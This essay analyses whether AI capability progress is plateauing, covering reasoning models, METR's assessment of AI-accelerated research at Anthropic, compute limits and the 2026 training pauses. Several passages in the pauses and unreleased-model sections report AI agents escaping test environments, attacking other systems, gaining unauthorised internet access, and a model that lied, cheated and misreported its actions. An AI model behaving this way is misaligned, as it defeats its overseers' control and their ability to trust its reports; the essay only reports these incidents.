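Until 2024, a developer who wanted a better language model mainly spent more on pretraining. Reasoning models gave developers two other ways to improve results with more compute. They could do far more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. They could also let the finished model think for longer, writing pages of working in which it tried different approaches and checked the results before answering. The developer pays for reinforcement learning once per model, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer.

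A new method can bring a one-off jump, a steeper slope or both. Suppose capability stands at level *a* when the method arrives and had been growing by *b* a year. After *t* more years it is

*a* + *J* + (*b* + *c*)*t*

*J* is the jump, which might come from drawing out an ability that the base model already had. The extra yearly gain, *c*, lasts only while developers can keep putting more into the method and getting more out of it. After that, *c* falls to zero and growth returns to its earlier rate, *b*, though the gains already made remain. Progress therefore slows when a method matures, but capability plateaus only if *b* has also fallen to almost zero.

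The first reasoning models seem to have brought both a jump in capability and a steeper slope. According to Epoch AI, o1-preview scored 3.1 points higher on the ECI in September 2024 than the best non-reasoning model, an update of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but their uncertainty intervals overlapped. By December, o1 was 7.5 points above the best non-reasoning model, and the intervals no longer overlapped. The widening gap suggests a steeper slope, but two comparisons can't rule out a single jump that OpenAI released in two stages.

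Time horizons suggest that the faster growth after o1 mattered more than the jump to o1 itself. In the rounded figures that Understanding AI lists, GPT-4 could do 4-minute tasks in March 2023 and o1 could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024. That is a doubling about every six months, close to METR's long-run rate, so on this measure o1 mostly made up for the flat year after GPT-4. GPT-5 reached 3 hours only eight months later, a doubling in less than four months.

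### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared eight curves on each of its four measures of capability. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The others were a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend once, and four curves that steepen smoothly at different rates.

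Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the data. Its main criterion was the typical error over the six months after each fit. This is a much harder test than the one Ge and the Bastanis used for their sigmoid.

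Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four versions of the data, including one with only the record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases from three companies. It also checked whether leaving out a single observation would change which curve fit best. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

The two separate lines, with the jump and steeper trend for reasoning models described earlier, predicted best across the three measures that sped up. But on each measure alone, several smoothly steepening curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

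The pair of lines had an advantage over most of its rivals because it used information about which models were reasoning models, while the smooth curves used only the dates. Six of the eight curves also cannot show a slowdown, whatever the data. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but almost no evidence about whether it will level off.

The timing is uncertain too. Another analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 on the ECI, where growth sped up by 90%, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons, where it sped up by 40%. April is five months before o1-preview came out. That date could be off by several months, but if it is roughly right, something other than released reasoning models started the recovery.

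WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line best predicted its scores. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions as restricted as those in WeirdML. If so, models improved at what they were trained to do, and those gains carried over to other tasks less than the other measures imply. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change of pace.

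The same doubt applies to the three measures that did accelerate. They consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, which companies have deliberately trained models on. Reinforcement learning could keep raising these scores for years while progress on strategy, teaching or literary criticism continued at the old pace or stopped. Epoch AI says it would like to include more benchmarks from other fields.

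### The case that the boost is temporary

Companies at first spent only a small part of their training budgets on reinforcement learning. They could therefore increase that part much faster than their total spending, but only while it remained small. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, bases its forecast of a slowdown on this argument.

In the invented example below, total training compute grows fivefold a year, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds five points of capability.

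| Year | Share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning | Growth in that spending over the year | Gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | | |
| 1 | 10% | 50-fold | 8.5 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25-fold | 7.0 points |
| 3 | 50% | 5-fold | 3.5 points |

The gain halves in the third year because the developer can no longer shift more of its compute to reinforcement learning. The method works as well as before, but observers who saw only the last column might conclude that it was failing.

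Longer thinking has a similar limit. Suppose an answer costs 10 cents at first, and each further gain takes ten times as much thinking. The next three gains would raise the cost to $1, $10 and $100. Many customers would pay $1 for a better answer, but few questions are worth $100. If computing prices halved every year, it would take 3.3 years for the same money to buy ten times as much thinking. Longer thinking would then continue to bring progress, but much more slowly than when companies first discovered that people would pay for it.

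The philosopher Toby Ord has argued in a series of essays that longer thinking was the main driver of recent gains. *METR time horizons now 10x year* says that if he is right, progress should soon return to its pre-2024 pace. It also cites a rebuttal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

The essay's best guess was that growth in time horizons would start to slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027. It said companies could probably scale up reinforcement learning for little more than another year. Even after growth slowed, two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. That is roughly two extra years of progress at the old pace.

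The 2026 results don't show the slowdown starting. In November the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, about the same as when the essay appeared, and the ECI had kept rising at roughly its earlier rate. A chart in the essay shows one version of the slowdown, with seven-month doublings returning by the end of 2026, which now looks wrong. But the 2026 results can't refute the forecast in the essay's text, which allows until 2027. In a 2026 discussion of his series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

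A reader of the essay found some support for the argument about shares of compute in METR's 80% horizons. These barely grew after GPT-4, rose rapidly while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and seemed to return to their old slope after o3, as the argument predicts. Another reader found that Claude Opus 4.6 lay close to the same line. But the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, was about four times as long, so the return to the old slope was brief or never happened.

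It is hard to say why the slowdown didn't come. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, which is hard to check because companies don't publish how they divide their compute. Pretraining also began to improve quickly again at OpenAI in 2026. And AI may have been speeding up the research itself, which the essay had said could make its forecast wrong. The essay guessed that AI would roughly double the speed of companies' research once models had time horizons of about six months, which would happen in early 2028 on the trends of early 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that something like this doubling came more than a year sooner, when horizons were about a week.

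### What METR did at Anthropic

AI-assisted research differs from reinforcement learning, which improves a model directly. A good AI research assistant helps people find improvements of every kind, including new ways to use reinforcement learning. If this works, it could prolong the progress from several methods at once.

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on it. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and saw internal data on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods, its compute, its headcount and its unreleased models' scores. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

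The staff judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They had reason to be surprised, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute make a marked acceleration unlikely unless some other input grows remarkably, as METR explains in the German translation of the report's opening in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

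The main public evidence is that growth in Anthropic's version of the ECI sped up 1.9-fold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer statement that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9 estimate covers only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

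When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case the 1.9 is probably too high. It also suggests that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a worse guide to real progress. Anthropic might also have been catching up with its rivals, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier does. The 1.4 figure is still an acceleration, and it is more relevant to a general plateau because a ceiling concerns the best models from any company.

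The result also depends on models the public has never seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Thezvi concedes that someone with only the released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off step up and that the pace had not otherwise changed. The unreleased models make a steeper trend more likely than a one-off jump. Anthropic's published documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the new models.

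Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In an August report, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relates that METR also read the private version of that report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

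### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI adds about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 times the old rate, and without AI Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

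It gives a more confident account of what did not cause the acceleration. thezvi quotes its finding that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow any faster. This matters to anyone expecting a plateau because it means Anthropic got more progress out of roughly the same growth in compute, though not that Anthropic could have done without that growth.

Employees' impressions are a poor measure of the effect. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and speeding up one person's tasks doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February report, partly because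 its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The amount of code gives a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies a more than twofold increase in researchers' effective output from coding agents alone. All the standard economic models he tried gave that result, but he had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. AI-written code can be wordy, and a company that can produce code almost for free will also produce some it hardly needs. Kwa acknowledges that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

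AI was still mostly an assistant. METR was told that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Progress could accelerate further if models learn to do more of the work alone. But human researchers could become the limit, because they still have to choose what to try and judge the results.

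METR looked for other limits and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current one. Companies can also miss a bottleneck until they reach it, especially a sudden one such as a shortage of text.

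### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and its cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the decision. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

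thezvi reads the public report as the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and suspects that the hidden part is stronger. Perhaps it is. But METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers shouldn't assume that the missing pages would settle the matter in either direction.

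METR faced some pressures on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admits that criticising redactions could lose it future access to companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and news of rapid progress might attract investors. Yet METR criticised the redactions and published reasons why its estimate might be too high. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but less than a result that others could reproduce.

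METR also assessed Anthropic's August account of the risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR thought Anthropic might have underestimated its own progress.

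### Naam's weak loop

Some people expect recursive self-improvement, in which better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts the full version less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data reaches nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

Naam doubts that the loop is strong enough. In Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simplified version of the argument shows what this would mean. Suppose one unit of improvement in AI leads, through better research, to another *r* units, which lead to *r*² more. As long as *r* is below 1, the total is

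1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

On a scale where the loop sustains itself when *r* is 1, Naam's estimate puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2. Each unit of improvement would then grow to a total of between 1.11 and 1.25 units. AI would add to every advance that people and computing power made possible, but it could not replace people or computing power.

If the loop is weak, progress still depends on growing budgets and would fade if investors stopped paying for more chips. If *r* is 1 or above, progress could continue with a fixed stock of chips. METR's result doesn't show which is the case, because Anthropic's inputs kept growing throughout the period METR studied.

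Naam's best evidence concerns how little extra output comes from extra AI activity. At OpenAI, the number of tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A common way to describe such returns is

output = input<sup>*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, doubling the output takes twice the input. When *p* is 0.5, it takes 4 times the input, at 0.2 it takes 32 times, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. OpenAI's figures imply a *p* of about 0.1.

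That calculation is probably too pessimistic about research as a whole. If OpenAI's supply of chips for experiments grew slowly, no amount of AI assistance could have greatly increased the number it ran. The assistants may also have helped researchers choose or analyse experiments better, which a count of experiments would miss. Still, the figures are a good reason not to measure progress by tokens or lines of code.

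Naam also argues that people who forecast runaway progress expect too much from running many AI researchers in parallel. In an illustrative model, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6 at a given level of existing software. The experiments Naam reviews show much smaller gains from adding agents to a single hard problem. Each tenfold increase in agents brings at best about the same improvement as the previous one, and sometimes less.

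OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. This seems to contradict Naam, but we can't tell from the announcement how much the last 9,000 agents contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to try equally hard problems with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. Naam himself says there are too few experiments on large groups. He agrees that large groups are useful for getting through many separate tasks quickly. A lot of AI research consists of such tasks, such as testing hundreds of small changes to a training method.

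The two sides disagree less about whether AI progress will plateau than about whether it will explode. Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. In September, he saw no signs of acceleration. METR's finding counts against that view, at least at one company and on tasks that are easy to check. But he could accept that the pace has doubled and still hold that it will not keep doubling.

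He also points out that each new improvement takes more effort as the easy ones run out. Anthropic has said that better AI was key to keeping up its current pace, so some of the help from AI may be offsetting this growing difficulty. If AI assistance stopped getting better, progress might drop below its old rate instead of returning to it.

Faster research could make progress reach a ceiling sooner. Suppose today's methods would yield six more years of improvements at the old pace. At twice the pace, researchers would find them all in three years. An acceleration shows that progress has not yet reached the ceiling, but it shows very little about how high the ceiling is unless AI also helps discover new methods.

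### Signs that a method is running out

If reinforcement learning teaches models to solve problems in general, its gains should spread to work that no program can grade. There is little evidence that they do. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration at Anthropic extends to broader, less well-defined tasks. One simple test would be to run the models of 2026 on WeirdML V2. If their scores rose above the earlier linear trend, the gains would have spread to at least one setting that companies had not trained for. If the scores stayed on the trend, it would seem more likely that the acceleration was limited to skills the models had practised.

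The returns on each method are a better guide to whether progress will continue than the amount of time that has passed. Outsiders can measure the returns on thinking time by giving the same model different amounts of it and comparing the scores. If a tenfold increase in thinking helps each new generation less than the previous one, on tests that still have room to rise, the method's returns are diminishing. Outsiders can't do the same for reinforcement learning, because they don't know how much compute went into it. A company could help by publishing reinforcement learning's share of its training compute, even a year late. If that share was already half in early 2026, the year's continued progress would count heavily against the argument that the boost must fade once the share stops growing. If it was 5%, that argument has barely been tested.

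A successor is most informative when it is already showing results as doubts about the older method spread, as o1-preview was in November 2024. The case for AI-assisted research as a successor is weaker because the clearest evidence comes from one company's unreleased models. That case would be much stronger if several developers' released models improved at the faster pace, or if the pace continued after growth in compute had slowed.

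The end of 2027 will test the forecasts of a temporary boost. If METR's time horizons are still doubling every four months, measured on tasks that are long enough, those forecasts will have been wrong. A return to a doubling time of seven months would mean the boost was temporary, but horizons would still be growing more than threefold a year.

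## Could a shortage, a pause or an unreleased model look like a plateau?

Yes, publicly visible progress can level off while AI still has room to improve if the supply of chips or other inputs grows more slowly, developers choose to wait, or they keep their best models to themselves. To rule these out, an observer needs to know how much compute went into each new model, when its developer finished it, and whether anyone held it back on purpose. The safety pauses of 2026 were too short to look like a plateau. Companies have kept releasing models since, but it is too early to say whether progress has returned to its old rate.

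### Gains per unit of compute

Suppose training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, and each tenfold increase adds 20 points to the ECI. Fivefold growth is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the ECI would rise 14 points a year, which matches its actual rate since September 2024. If compute grew about 2.2-fold a year, half as fast on that scale, the ECI would rise 7 points a year.

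| Invented case | Growth in compute over the year | Gain over the year | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 5-fold | 14 points | 20 points |
| Shortage | 2.2-fold | 7 points | 20 points |
| Weaker returns | 5-fold | 7 points | 10 points |
| Freeze | none | 0 points | unknown |
| Plateau | 5-fold | 0 points | 0 points |

Yearly gains alone don't show whether a slowdown comes from a shortage or weaker returns, or whether it is a freeze or a plateau. The last column distinguishes a shortage from weaker returns, but it can't distinguish a freeze from a plateau, because nobody has tried more compute during a freeze. OpenAI may reach the second row before long, because its training runs can't indefinitely outgrow its total stock of compute, which Epoch AI estimates is growing at about the rate in that row.

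The example treats compute as the only source of progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include better methods too, but assume that finding them takes chips for experiments. Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

*Y* is METR's 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute, and *A* is the efficiency of the methods. *E* is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. A larger *λ* means that extra experiments help more, and a larger *β* means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once growth has settled down, and if *C* and *E* grow together,

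growth rate of horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. When compute grows more slowly, both training and the search for better methods slow down, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

To test part of this, Whitfill and his co-authors used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope relating time horizon to training compute explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups of results they compared. They estimate this slope, *γ*, at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold even without better methods. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps partly because Meta trained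 every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. Whitfill and his co-authors don't consider the evidence decisive.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. These dates are now outdated because the forecast extends METR's old trend of one doubling every seven months. On that trend, models would have managed week-long tasks around the start of 2028, but they were reportedly finishing them by November 2026.

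The proportional rule may also be too pessimistic. It assumes that methods can't improve quickly without more chips. When the researchers allowed for continued growth in OpenAI's human staff, halving the growth of compute cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. AI assistants could soften the effect further, and METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute suggests that they already do. But the assistants also run on chips, so a severe shortage would limit their use.

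### How to recognise a shortage

The leading developers had ready access to capital in late 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That was the largest such sale on record. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Companies can't immediately buy everything a training run needs, even if they have the money. A data centre needs power before its chips are of any use, and AI chips need large amounts of fast memory. If either ran short, companies would keep ordering and prices would rise, while the compute used to train their new models grew slowly. A technical ceiling should instead reduce demand for training, because companies would have little reason to pay for a larger run that brought no improvement. The market price of chips is only a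 moderately good way to tell the two apart, however, because heavy use of existing models could keep it high even at a ceiling.

Small experiments would help to tell a chip shortage from a plateau. A developer short of chips can still train a range of small models with its newest methods and measure how much they improve with each tenfold increase in compute. If those gains hold up, the shortage is the more likely cause of a flat record. Small experiments can't, however, rule out a limit that appears only in very large models.

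### The cost of setting a record

Developers also use compute to run finished models, and record scores have become much more expensive to achieve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

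Both trends can hold at once. If computing an answer becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the last.

The share of the gains that comes from higher spending varies. The researchers looked at models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and compared their progress with and without adjusting for cost. They measured progress in log-odds, where an increase of 1 raises a score from 50% to 73%.

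| Benchmark | Gain per year | Gain per year at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 2.60 | 2.20 |

About half of the progress on science questions was associated with higher spending, compared with a much smaller share in coding and mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved performance in coding and mathematics without directly making answers more expensive. But their comparison used only 13 data points from SWE-bench. It used 53 from GPQA-Diamond, but only seven of those models had set outright records, and among them, adjusting for cost made no difference.

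In their charts, GPQA-Diamond scores had levelled off among models that cost less than a given amount to run, while the highest score at any price kept rising. A customer with a small fixed budget could have concluded that AI had stopped improving at science. If investors or customers refused to pay more for each answer, the highest score at any price might level off too.

Testing the best model on a larger budget would show whether that had happened. Falling prices are weaker evidence, because developers could keep making the same top performance cheaper for years after reaching a ceiling.

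### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. The first pause came after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports.

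In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found.

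Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay.

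These delays are short compared with the errors in capability measurements. The table assumes that a company made no progress during the delay and would otherwise have gained 14 ECI points a year and doubled its time horizon every 3.6 months. Since much of the work continued, the estimates in the first two rows are probably too high. The third row concerns Mythos, which Anthropic had built but did not release generally for about four months, so that delay affects only the public record.

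| Delay | Length | ECI points lost | Shortfall in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses combined | 25 days | 1.0 | 15% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 6 weeks | 1.6 | 23% |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | about 4 months | 4.7 | 54% |

Outsiders would struggle to see either training delay in the data because of the usual uncertainty in both measures. But the hold on Mythos was long enough to notice, at least for anyone who followed only Anthropic.

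A pause delays later gains in capability but doesn't change their rate. Observers need several models released after the pause to tell whether this has happened. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan site.

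The releases show that companies are still producing models, but they don't establish the rate of improvement. At the old pace, ECI scores would have risen by about two points in the seven weeks after OpenAI resumed training, too little to distinguish that pace from one half as fast. METR's November finding that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months doesn't establish the rate either, because GPT-6 Astra, the leading example in reports of the finding, came out before the September pause.

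### Slower progress without a restart date

Some safety measures continue to slow work after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of models) being monitored. If a company had to add 20% to all its computing, it would get about 17% less work from the same chips. At fivefold yearly growth, it would make up the loss in about six weeks. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its wider security work, but gives no figure.

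Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, so a wait that long could often leave its researchers using a model one generation out of date and missing part of the benefit of each new one.

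A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Unlike a pause, this has no end date, and outsiders could easily mistake its effect for diminishing returns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expected progress to "still seem fast" under the slowdown he proposed, so a completely flat record would mean a greater slowdown than his policy was meant to produce.

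At present, the easiest way to recognise a deliberate delay is to compare companies. A ceiling on current methods should hold back both Google and Anthropic, but Google kept releasing models while Anthropic postponed its next training run. This comparison would no longer work if a law or an agreement slowed every company at once. Observers would then need to know what the developers had working internally.

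### When the best models stay inside

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of an unreleased model. OpenAI planned to release it in October but dropped the plan in late September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. If the model met that expectation, OpenAI could build a more capable model than the best public one.

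A cancelled release is ambiguous evidence, though. A company with a disappointing model would also have reason to shelve it, and safety would be a more flattering explanation than weak results. OpenAI did say specifically that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done, but it published no scores that would let outsiders compare 6.1 with the model before it.

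The effect of a gap between internal and public models depends on whether the gap is changing. If a company always releases models two months after finishing them, the public record has the right slope and is merely two months late. In symbols, if *I* is internal capability and *g* is the gap, public capability is

*P*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − *g*)

and its rate of growth is

*P*′(*t*) = *I*′(*t* − *g*) × (1 − *g*′)

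where *g*′ is how fast the gap is growing. If the gap lengthens by a month every month, *g*′ is 1 and the public record is flat, however quickly the internal models improve.

The table shows three hypothetical companies that have each been improving at 14 points a year. From the start of the year, the first continues at that rate, the second doubles it, and the third stops improving.

| Internal gain over the year | Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Public gain over the year |
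|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 2 months | 2 months | 14 points |
| 28 points | 2 months | 7 months | 14 points |
| 0 points | 12 months | 12 months | 14 points |

The public record is the same in all three cases. The third company is releasing models it finished before it reached its limit, so its customers won't notice the limit until the backlog runs out. A year's backlog is probably unrealistic. With a four-month gap, like the one for Mythos, a company could conceal a halt for about four months at the old rate of improvement, or longer if it spaced out its releases. Competition discourages such delays, because a rival may release something better first.

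### Reasons to shade the account

Developers have reasons to exaggerate how capable their unreleased models are. A company selling shares benefits if investors believe those models are far ahead. Warnings about dangerous capabilities can also serve a commercial purpose. In Freedom Bunker's article, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulation aimed at frontier companies would let the established ones write the rules and shut out newcomers.

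They also have reasons to play progress down. A report of faster progress may alert competitors or regulators, and it can create new burdens inside the company. For example, once OpenAI decided Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it had to apply its strictest security to all work with the model, and a significant number of its training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for that security in mid-August.

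Anthropic's delay shows how hard such accounts are to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blog still accepts that Anthropic changed its schedule, because the company's share-sale filing of 26 October had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) adds that Anthropic warned in the same filing that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. That makes the filing better evidence than Amodei's later essay, though neither lets outsiders verify the dates.

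The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Tech Trenches reports that the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the news came out, though it notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and replies that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't.

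### Disclosures that would settle it

The most useful disclosure would be the date a company finished training each frontier model, released or not, and the model's score on a fixed set of private tests. Publishing these results six months late would protect most commercial secrets and still show whether the gap between released and unreleased models was growing. The third invented company's internal scores would be flat from the start of the year.

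The company would also have to publish how much compute it used for each result, with separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the tests. Flat scores from models trained with similar amounts of compute would be consistent with a shortage. If compute had grown tenfold and scores were still flat on tests where higher scores were possible, a plateau would be much more likely.

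Outside evaluators should run the tests themselves and agree beforehand on a few numbers that the company can't remove, to avoid redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic. They also need continued access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An evaluator based permanently inside a company could keep a sealed record of the planned start date for each large training run, so that any delay announced later could be checked against the original date.

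## What can revenue and adoption say about capability?

Revenue and adoption figures are weak evidence about whether AI capability has reached a plateau. They depend on prices, competition and how quickly firms reorganise their work, so they could keep rising for years after models stopped improving, or stall while models improved. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat in October and November 2026, for example, while Anthropic's grew by $10 billion in October alone. Money does affect capability directly, because a company that can't raise enough has to train less.

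### The case for revenue

Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, which can rise because the answers leaked. Customers who get no useful work from a model will eventually stop paying. Revenue tracks usefulness most closely when customers pay by use. Anthropic calls this its "pay-for-intelligence" model, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the company expects most of its revenue to keep coming from such charges. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based revenue rose $24.2 billion from a year earlier and subscription revenue rose $6.5 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

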